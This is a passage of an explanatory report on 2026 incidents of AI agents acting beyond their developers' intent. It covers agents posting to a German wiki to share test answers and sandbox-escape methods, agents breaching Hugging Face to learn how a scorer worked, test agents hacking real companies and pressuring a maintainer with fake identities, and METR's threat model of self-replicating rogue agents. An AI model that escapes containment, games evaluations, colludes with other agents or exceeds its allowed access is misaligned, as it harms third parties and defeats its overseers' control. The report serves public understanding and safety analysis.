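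Matplotlib requires a human to take part in every code contribution, to limit the burden on its volunteers. Shambaugh had also reserved this task for beginners so that they could learn how to contribute. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he spent longer describing and testing the improvement than he would have needed to make it himself. Teaching a newcomer may give the project another maintainer later, whereas an agent that completes the task only takes away a beginner's chance to learn. The maintainers eventually decided that the improvement was too fragile to use.

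The attack harmed Shambaugh's reputation and took up his time, but it did not damage the software. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations he had never written, and later admitted that an AI tool had invented them. Shambaugh suspects that the tool could not read his blog because he blocks AI crawlers. If so, blocking them helped put false text on a major news site. The site withdrew the article, but stored web crawls may still contain it.

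It is unclear whether the agent wrote the post attacking Shambaugh on its operator's orders or without being told to, and he considers both possible. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents. OpenClaw's default instructions include "have opinions", and the agent could edit those instructions itself. The operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, and left it running for six days after the attack.

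If nobody ordered the attack, the agent may have acted against its operator's wishes, which would make the incident a small case of rogue behaviour, though the operator could have switched the agent off at any time. Most of the other AI-written submissions came from people who wanted a reward, credit, publicity or a safer program, so these cases are not evidence of rogue agents. They do show a weakness that a rogue agent could exploit by opening free accounts, submitting plausible work and returning under a new name after each ban, as some of curl's human reporters did.

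## OpenAI's agents on a German wiki in 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents posted thousands of messages to each other on a nearly forgotten German wiki. They were supposed to look up information within a time limit, and they used the wiki to share the answers. Nobody is known to have told them to post anything, whereas people decided to submit most of the AI-written reports sent to curl.

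Researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen made the episode public on September 4 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They call their account of events a best guess because they could see only what the agents had written on public pages. Only OpenAI has the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

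### A timed exercise with shared answers

The agents received questions in series, usually of five. In one series, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question. During a break of about 43 minutes, it could then search the web, but it didn't know what would come next. After the break, it had only about a minute for a follow-up question.

Many questions differed only in a detail such as the year, the country or the US state, according to Assodigitale's *Rapporto* (2026), an Italian summary of the findings. The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* that some agents also received questions that others had already answered. An agent with only a minute to find a wage statistic might well fail, but it could easily copy the number from a page where another agent had left it.

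OpenAI meant the agents to read the web but not write to it. The agents found a way around that restriction. The researchers could not tell whether the exercise was a test or part of the agents' training.

The site the agents used most was DSEWiki (Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki), a 25-year-old wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. People had made only about 20 edits to it in the previous ten years.

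The first attempt the researchers found was on May 11, when agents tried to edit a different public wiki. The agents first wrote to DSEWiki on May 24, starting with lists of links useful for their tasks. On June 2 a human moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

Activity jumped on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week, more than one a minute. They now addressed each other directly, asked for answers and pooled their results. They also shared ways around the limits of their working environment. On June 20, one agent reported that such a method had worked, 14 minutes after another had posted it. Some agents tried to predict which questions they would get next, and some posed as a site administrator, using an account with almost the same name.

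The edits stopped abruptly on June 22, after agents had been active on 26 of the previous 30 days. They resumed only on July 1 and 2, in a burst on a different topic.

### How many posts there were

News reports give either 15,000 edits or 18,000 posts. The larger figure is the researchers' total for all the wikis they examined. The smaller one, "more than 15,000", is Reuters' figure for DSEWiki alone, according to Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives a more exact number for DSEWiki, nearly 17,000. That is about 850 times as many edits as people had made there in a decade.

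All these figures are minimums, because DSEWiki does not record very short edits and a few deleted pages cannot be recovered.

The number of agents is much less certain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts carry 3,700 different names, but the agents chose these themselves and could have used several each or shared them.

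### Cleaning up by hand

DSEWiki's administrator could not delete the posts as fast as the agents wrote them, according to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. The backlog therefore grew, as curl's review queue did.

On June 19 one of the agents posted a warning that the administrator was deleting the pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

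Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DSEWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that DSEWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). The cleanup took a volunteer a few hours, a small burden partly because almost nobody else was using the site. If a backup from early May existed, the operator could have restored the whole wiki from it and lost hardly any human work. On a busy wiki, restoring a backup would erase thousands of genuine edits, so somebody would have to separate the good edits from the bad.

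The flood ended because the agents stopped, and the clean-up contributed little. In early September the operator began to require a password-protected account for editing, according to *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal*, an article on the German site ifun.de. This ended 25 years in which anyone could edit DSEWiki. The agents had stopped two months earlier, so the operator may have been responding as much to the sudden publicity as to the agents.

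This is a very small example of the last step in the infrastructure chain. Anyone can still read the wiki, and few people will miss being able to edit it. The same restriction would do far more damage to sites that depend on contributions from strangers.

### Evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

The researchers identified the agents as OpenAI's from several kinds of evidence. Many of the agents had names such as OpenAIResearcher or OAIResearchMar26, but this is weak evidence on its own because anybody can choose a name. About 98.5% of the edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other companies.

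The wiki's first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI came on June 21, and the edits stopped the next day. On June 26, visits came from 33 such addresses. The researchers infer from the timing that staff at OpenAI had found the message board and shut the agents down.

An OpenAI spokesperson at first would not say whether the agents belonged to the company, and pointed out that OpenAI had not been able to review the findings before publication, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). OpenAI soon confirmed on X that the agents were its own. It did not comment on the details, so nobody outside the company knows why the agents stopped, who at OpenAI knew about them in June, or whether they were being trained or tested.

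### Messages on other sites

Other investigators then searched for the same agents elsewhere, looking for text and usernames that matched the posts on the German wiki, or for pages about the same obscure statistics. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI found 18 previously undisclosed sites, Von Arx's group found 23, and Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found at least 10. Reuters could not verify every site, but everyone its reporters spoke to agreed that there were more than 10.

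Most of these places were as obscure as DSEWiki. They included wikis about puzzle games, a hobbyist site about text-editing software and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. Another was a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher in Massachusetts had set up in 2008. Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that agents made nearly 30 edits to it between May and July and left links to help each other with their tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages, some about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

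Agents also used link shorteners, which turn long web addresses into short ones, at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee and the University of Toronto. At Vanderbilt, DeGraff found that agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The public log of these requests also showed the agents' queries to an FBI crime-data service, along with one user's access key, a code that identifies who is making a request. Almost anyone could get a key, and some holders did not guard theirs well, so the agents may have found this one online. Since the crime figures are public, the main risk was that other people would use the key in its owner's name.

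The time the edits and messages went unnoticed is more worrying than their number, since a few dozen edits or a hundred short messages would hardly affect a website. Several of these sites have no active administrator, and the owners Reuters contacted did not reply. DSEWiki's moderator at least saw the posts within days.

### Findings since October

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, has since checked its own records. Its report, *OpenAI "rogue" agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), published on October 5, describes edits that the Foundation believes came from OpenAI's agents. Almost all were test edits in practice areas, and none appeared on pages that ordinary readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to make it fetch data from other websites, and the Foundation considers these potentially malicious. Agents also tried and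 failed to misuse a public note-taking service. Some left notes there about their tasks, but the Foundation found no sign that agents had coordinated with each other on its sites. It also found no sign that they had gained access to its systems or private data.

The traffic was more serious, as the agents made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search Wikimedia's database of facts. The Foundation thinks this may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. OpenAI said it was reviewing the activity with the Foundation, but it had not confirmed any link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

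A few million requests is a small number compared with Wikipedia's page views, which reach up to 15 billion a month. But a database query usually takes far more computing to answer than a request for a stored article, so even a modest number of queries can overload the servers. If the link is confirmed, this will be a better example of damage to infrastructure than anything that happened on DSEWiki, because the agents would have helped interrupt a service that people were using.

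The research company Transluce described failed attempts to get into a Canadian and a US government website, according to 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026). The methods resembled those Transluce had previously attributed to OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not have enough evidence to attribute these attempts to them. The Canadian government saw no sign of a breach. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI's runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* reports that Asymmetric Security, in a separate 48-hour investigation, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had probed 55 more websites between March and September.

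If those dates are right, the activity began two months before the first known attempt to edit a wiki and continued long after the agents had left DSEWiki. The activity also shows that the early counts were incomplete. Von Arx had warned in September that "we have no idea how much is out there".

### Test answers in a web crawl

The posts on DSEWiki burdened the site and also contained text that could end up in training data. Much of that text consisted of answers to the questions in OpenAI's exercise. If a later model trains on those answers, that would be benchmark leakage, in which test questions or answers appear in training data and make later test scores unreliable.

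Suppose that a model can answer a share *s* of a test's questions by its own research, and that it has memorised the correct answers to a share *l* of all the questions. Its score will be

l + (1 − l)s.

A model that could answer 40% of the questions without memorising them would score 52% if it had also memorised a fifth of all the answers. Its developer would see a 12-point improvement without any gain in ability.

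This step is an inference, because nobody has reported that a web crawl collected the agents' answers or that any developer trained on them. There are also reasons to expect the effect to be small. Crawlers rarely visit obscure pages, so they may have missed a page that the administrator deleted within a few days. The questions drew largely on public statistics, so the correct figures were already online, and the agents added only the pairing of a question with an answer. The agents worked in a hurry and nobody marked their answers, so some of the leaked answers are probably wrong. The questions also came in many versions, so memorising the figure for one state would not help with a question about another.

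Deleting the pages did not remove the answers from the web. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from DSEWiki's edit history and put a searchable copy online, with personal information removed. Willison turned the data into a 68-megabyte database that anyone can download. Outsiders need these copies to check the researchers' claims, but the copies also give crawlers more chances to collect the answers. A developer who knows about the copies can exclude them from a training set, but it is harder to exclude messages on sites that nobody has found yet.

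The posts are much less likely to have planted a backdoor like the one in Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiment. If each of the 18,000 posts were a separate page and survived filtering at the same rate as the pages crawled for *Olmo 3*, about 225 would reach a training set. The real number is almost certainly far lower because many posts were edits to the same page and many pages would never be crawled. The posts also covered many subjects instead of repeating one trigger phrase.

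The copied answers could also cause problems more directly, without a crawl of the wiki. If the exercise was a test, its results became unreliable once agents began copying each other's answers. If it was training, the consequences could be worse, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts and makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to them. An agent that copied the right answer from the wiki would have been rewarded for cheating. Willison suggests that this could also explain how so many agents found the same obscure site, since training might have taught the model where to look. Only OpenAI has the records to check this.

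### The dispute over disclosure

OpenAI's critics object more to the company's silence about the posts than to the posts themselves. The table combines the timeline on collusion.wiki with OpenAI's later statements.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 21 | Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visit DSEWiki |
| June 26 | 33 such addresses visit on one day |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its final report on the break-in at Hugging Face, without explicitly mentioning the wiki |
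| September 4 | The researchers publish their findings |
| September 4 or 5 | OpenAI confirms that the agents were its own |
| September 9 | Reuters reports on more sites; OpenAI says it is conducting a broader review |

If the June visitors were OpenAI's staff, at least some people at the company knew about the wiki 75 days before the public did. In its first story, which Willison quotes, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. The sources also said that some investigators at the company wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, but this denial does not cover other colleagues.

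The owners of the affected sites had the strongest claim to be told. Leitner said on September 9 that OpenAI had not contacted him, and the company did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting site owners. A warning in June could have prompted the owners of other wikis to check their logs while agents were still posting on them.

OpenAI's main defence is that the incident was not serious enough. It said that it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". It also rejected the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* entry. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, thought that some of the attempts to tamper with the site could count as hacking. The distinction matters because companies have established procedures for reporting cyberattacks, but none that fit thousands of unwanted posts on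 a wiki. OpenAI has promised a new policy for disclosing incidents that fall short of a conventional attack, in effect admitting a gap in its existing practice.

Fortune (2026) reported on September 7 that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who has campaigned on AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. Willison doubts that a cover-up would have made sense, since the evidence was on public websites. But outside researchers did not find that evidence until late summer, and they still had to rely on OpenAI for confirmation.

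### An ordinary security failure

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI configured its test environment badly. Its restrictions relied on all websites behaving as they are supposed to, an assumption Willison calls "quite naïve". Satter and Seetharaman write that the activity falls short of hacking and is in some ways closer to spam. Leitner holds "the people and organizations behind it" responsible, not the machine. On this view, the remedy is better engineering, and calling the agents "rogue" distracts from the company's mistake.

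This explains how the agents were able to post, but they were still rogue in the sense used here. OpenAI had not intended them to write to the web, and they did so thousands of times. They also adapted to obstacles, including a volunteer who was deleting their pages, whereas a conventional spam program would have kept posting without a ZZZ page.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, suggests that such escapes may be "the new normal". He expects more capable agents to get better at creating their own ways to communicate, which would help them act as a group and could lead them to develop goals that nobody gave them. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, though Anthropic's own models have caused incidents too. The posts on DSEWiki support the first part of his argument but offer little support for the part about new goals, because nearly everything the agents wrote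 served their assigned task.

The two views mainly disagree about whether fixing the restrictions would solve the problem. Fixing them would have prevented the posts on DSEWiki. But agents that search for gaps and tell each other about them make every remaining gap more dangerous, and the later reports of activity through September suggest that OpenAI had not closed them all. The company still had some control because the agents ran on computers it paid for. If the researchers are right about June 22, it stopped them about a day after its staff looked at the wiki.

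## Agents that broke into shared services in 2026

The posts on DSEWiki burdened a site that almost nobody used, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, which AI developers around the world use.

Most software contains code that its makers did not write. They download packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. AI developers similarly get models and datasets from Hugging Face. This saves a lot of work, but because thousands of companies fetch code and data from the same few places, a fault in one of them can reach all of those companies.

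Many of these downloads are automatic. Suppose that N systems each fetch the newest version of a package once every T hours, at random times. If a harmful version stays online for h hours, and h is less than T, the number of systems it reaches is about

N × h/T.

If every system updates once a day and the registry removes the harmful version after an hour, a package with 240 users spreads it to about 10 of them, and one with 2.4 million users spreads it to about 100,000.

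### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model trained to be very persistent. It switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to be able to reach the internet or each other, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service. They found flaws in that service that let them reach the internet, and they also used it to post messages to each other.

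METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined it.

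Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, because the flaw they were supposed to use did not allow a break-in. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of secret data meant to prove that it had broken into the target. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate flags without breaking into anything, but they expected the scoring program to check the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face to look for other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked.

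Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, whereas Fortune (2026) describes a search for answers to the test. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents treated as a risk. The agents could have passed by submitting the generated flags, so they did not need the attack even to cheat.

Unlike the researchers who studied the German wiki, the investigators could read the agents' reasoning, so their account of the motive is fairly strong. Their numbers are approximate. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which Wijk and colleagues acknowledge were often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay them, but they accepted free credits for AI models and used about $400,000 worth.

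### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, August 26, agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get further in. They ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

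Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. The company also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. Other companies download these models, datasets, applications and packages, so the attack did not spread to those companies. The agents changed a private code repository and proposed the change for Hugging Face's software, but it never went into a release.

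Accounts differ on whether the agents took users' data. Rob T. Lee, who co-authored the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), wrote for the security training company SANS that, according to Hugging Face, the agents had not taken any. OpenAI reported a month later that an agent had downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account and that others had read rows from private datasets. OpenAI's account is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and the company had no reason to exaggerate its agents' misconduct.

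One agent also copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. If such rows came from a test for AI models, publishing them would be a small case of benchmark leakage. Changing a popular public dataset would be much more serious, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a model. The agents had credentials that let them write to some users' accounts, but they were looking for clues about a test and had nothing to gain from corrupting other people's training data.

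*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found four services besides Hugging Face that its agents breached. In its later report, OpenAI says the agents used a customer's account at one unnamed company to store stolen credentials, and a customer's application on the cloud service Modal as a base for the attack. OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage at the unnamed company, and Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

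### Warnings that OpenAI missed

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from July 9 to July 13, according to a company timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company detected the intrusion that week and announced it on July 16, but did not know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on July 20, nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. An alert about a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems had led its staff to files that the agents had stored elsewhere. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI warned it, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the intrusion.

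By then the attack had faded on its own. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The investigators do not know why. The agents had also found little that helped them trick the scorer, which gave the rest less reason to continue.

Signs of trouble went back two months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several of them or failed to act. The main ones in OpenAI's own account are these:

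| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 13 | Agents begin to exchange notes through the internal package service |
| May 26 | Agents use a flaw in the service to reach the internet; around this time an internal team sees disallowed internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym agents and their message board, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
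| July 4 | The agents' activity overloads the package service, which goes down |
| July 5 and 6 | OpenAI takes the damaged service offline and blocks the flaws it has found |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |

The outage on July 4 follows the infrastructure chain closely, but only OpenAI's researchers and their programs used that service.

### What the repairs cost

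Hugging Face fixed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and, by Lee's account, rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. It rebuilt so much because the agents had left test code on its machines that looked exactly like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Starting again from clean copies was safer than trying to work out whether each piece of code was harmful.

Safety rules on commercial AI models also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use AI to sort through the records, but the first models they tried refused because the material looked like a request for help with an attack. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The work then took hours rather than the usual days.

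Hugging Face's disclosure does not include the cost of this work, and the sums reported in the press measure other things. OpenAI used 3 million hours of computing on AI chips to investigate, which three experts told Forlini was worth between $4 million and $15 million. Some or all of it may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports a much larger sum, but this was Hugging Face's request, not a measured loss. According to TechSpot, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted computing power and records of the agents' activity instead of damages, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed.

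### Three break-ins by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations.

In every case Claude's task was to break into an invented target, and Claude was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

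In four runs, the invented company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and accessed a database with several hundred rows. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions that told the invented company's staff to install a PyPI package that did not exist, so it published a harmful package under that name. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that installs packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

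The package had not existed the day before, so it had no regular users and N in the formula was close to zero. The low count of 15 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in the same hour with a package that thousands of companies update automatically. PyPI limited the damage by removing the package quickly, and it did not need to know that an AI had uploaded it.

In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

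The earliest of these break-ins happened in April and went undiscovered for about three months. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face has a security team that watches for intrusions, but a smaller company may never learn that an agent has been in its systems. Other AI developers may also have similar incidents in records they have not searched.

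### The UK government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. Agents in a cybersecurity test had been targeting real people and organisations. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of finding it. It found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 10 of the test's 122 runs.

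The models were Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the legal news service Out-Law News. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the model was Mythos 5 and the activity began on July 25. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone outside.

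People have used the same method successfully. In 2024 a programmer found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Whoever planted it had spent over two years gaining the trust of the tool's only maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and needed help. The backdoor had reached only test versions of a few Linux systems, but it could have spread to servers around the world if the programmer hadn't happened to find it.

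An agent could try this on many projects at once, and maintainers who already have too many submissions to check, like those at curl, would find it harder to spot. The maintainer in the AISI case did not accept the code but still had to deal with a campaign of false messages, much as Scott Shambaugh did at Matplotlib.

AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122, or 8%, can't be compared with Anthropic's much lower rate, because AISI counted attempts on one or two challenges, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a wide variety of tests. The next table therefore compares the incidents by what happened and who noticed.

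| Incident | Scale | Discovery | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 700 agents over several days | Hugging Face noticed within days; OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible a week after the attack ended | Private data and credentials taken; about a third of the infrastructure rebuilt |
| Anthropic's tests | Six runs, three organisations | Anthropic searched its records, up to three months later | Several hundred rows of data exposed; harmful package run on 15 systems |
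| AISI's test | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI noticed on the fourth day | No known harm outside AISI |

Only the first case clearly involved rogue agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes one that recognised the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its peers were doing it. Anthropic's models mostly believed that the real systems belonged to the exercise and that they were following instructions, although Opus 4.7 continued after it realised the systems did not. AISI could not establish how far its agents understood that their targets were real, so it is uncertain whether they went rogue.

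### Earlier worms and outages

Programs not designed to be destructive have damaged shared systems before. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too slow to use.

NotPetya, malware built to destroy data, spread in 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian tax program. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. It severely disrupted companies far from Ukraine, including the shipping firm Maersk, which had to reinstall 45,000 computers.

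The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was an accident caused by a faulty update to the company's security software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed millions of Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of the packages they maintained, which infected other developers.

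| Event | Reach | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | $100,000 to $10 million |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies in more than 60 countries | More than $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies alone |
| npm worm, 2025 | More than 500 packages | No reliable total |

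These estimates vary in quality. The figure of 6,000 computers began as a guess that the Morris worm had infected a tenth of about 60,000 machines, and the US government's audit office gave a range of costs in which the highest was a hundred times the lowest. The White House put NotPetya's damage at $10 billion without publishing a detailed calculation. The CrowdStrike figure comes from the insurance firm Parametrix and includes only Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft.

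The agent incidents of 2026 were much smaller than NotPetya or the CrowdStrike outage. Even if Hugging Face lost the full $100 million it requested, that would be 1% of NotPetya's estimated cost. CrowdStrike's faulty update and Claude's harmful package were online for about the same length of time, but the update crashed more than half a million times as many machines as the package ran on.

As of October 2026, no AI agent is known to have interrupted an economically important service for the public. Hugging Face apologised for any disruption but did not report an outage. Nobody has confirmed that agents contributed to the outage of Wikimedia's query service in May, and most people and businesses do not use that service directly.

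Most of the cost of NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage came from work that stopped, as when ports could not unload ships and flights could not leave. OpenAI's agents copied data but left Hugging Face running, which may have depended more on the agents' goals than on their abilities. They had enough access to change Hugging Face's computing systems, and, according to Axios, one agent avoided deleting or restarting anything because of "huge ethical risks". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

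### An early warning or a containment failure

One reason to read the incidents as the first signs of a serious threat is how the agents worked together. Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have managed alone, partly because some gave up their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. Axios describes a scenario in which a swarm of agents attacks banks, hospitals or utilities faster than people can respond, and reports that more than 100 companies signed an open letter warning of far more widespread attacks. The scenario and the letter are weaker evidence, since neither shows that such an attack is near and some of the signatories sell AI or security products.

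On the other reading, the tests were badly contained and the remedy is better containment. Delangue told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' activity "sounds like 101". OpenAI could have stopped the test on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The models in the tests were also told to break into systems, and they ran without the safeguards used on public versions. OpenAI and Anthropic both say those safeguards would have detected or blocked what happened, though both companies sell the public versions and have an interest in saying so.

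The containment explanation fits Anthropic's incidents well. Anthropic calls them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. Checking the internet connection before the tests began would have prevented the intrusions at all three organisations.

It fits the Hugging Face case less well. By July 6, OpenAI had blocked the flaws it knew about, but two days later the agents were back on the internet through flaws that nobody had known of. A developer cannot block an unknown flaw in advance, but it can add more barriers behind the first, as OpenAI has since promised to do, or stop the test. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

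Better containment of tests would also not stop someone who deliberately uses agents to attack. A criminal would choose the target and might want the service to fail. Hugging Face's own AI tools noticed the intrusion before OpenAI made contact, which suggests that defenders can cope with agents that are not trying to do damage. Lee adds that agents have trouble telling real credentials from fake ones, so companies can plant fakes that set off an alarm when used.

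In all of these cases the testers could switch the models off. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family, but six days later it found another copy still running. A developer would have no such way to shut down agents that survive outside its systems.

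## METR's projection of agents that copy themselves

In November 2024, Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a projection of how AI agents could grow into a large population that no developer could switch off. Nobody is known to have found such a population since. Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have now broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but that a full escape is still hypothetical.

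### From one leaked model to a population

The projection runs as follows:

1. A model gets out of its developer's control. Someone steals it, the developer releases it for anyone to download, or the model copies itself out.
2. Agents that run on the model earn money and obtain computing power.
3. They spend what they earn on running more copies.
4. The authorities try to shut them down and fail.
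5. The population becomes large enough to do serious harm.

METR considered business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to transfer funds, as a source of money for the agents. It estimated that 5% of this market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That may be too high, since the FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in losses from such fraud in 2023, and 5% of that is $145 million. The estimate therefore has to include losses that victims never reported to the FBI.

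METR puts the dangerous scale at more than the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s. At that price, 10,000 of them would cost between $219 million and $350 million a year. METR's two figures are therefore consistent, since the income from fraud would roughly cover the rent.

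Rogue agents could not openly order thousands of chips, but they could use shell companies or buy gaming chips from ordinary shops. To avoid a shutdown, they could spread themselves over many small, hidden groups of computers. After talking to experts, METR concluded that agents skilled in known anonymity methods could probably hide most of these groups.

The researchers found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication but disagreed about how serious the threat is. METR gave it lower priority because every step has to succeed and much of the harm does not require replication. A criminal group or a government could pay for thousands of agents itself, and a model could do damage from inside its developer's data centres.

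AI companies also now give replication lower priority. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model is released. Over the same period, models became much better at the tasks that replication requires.

### Getting out

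A population of rogue agents no longer has to start with a stolen model, because capable models are free to download. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) cites outside estimates that these models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

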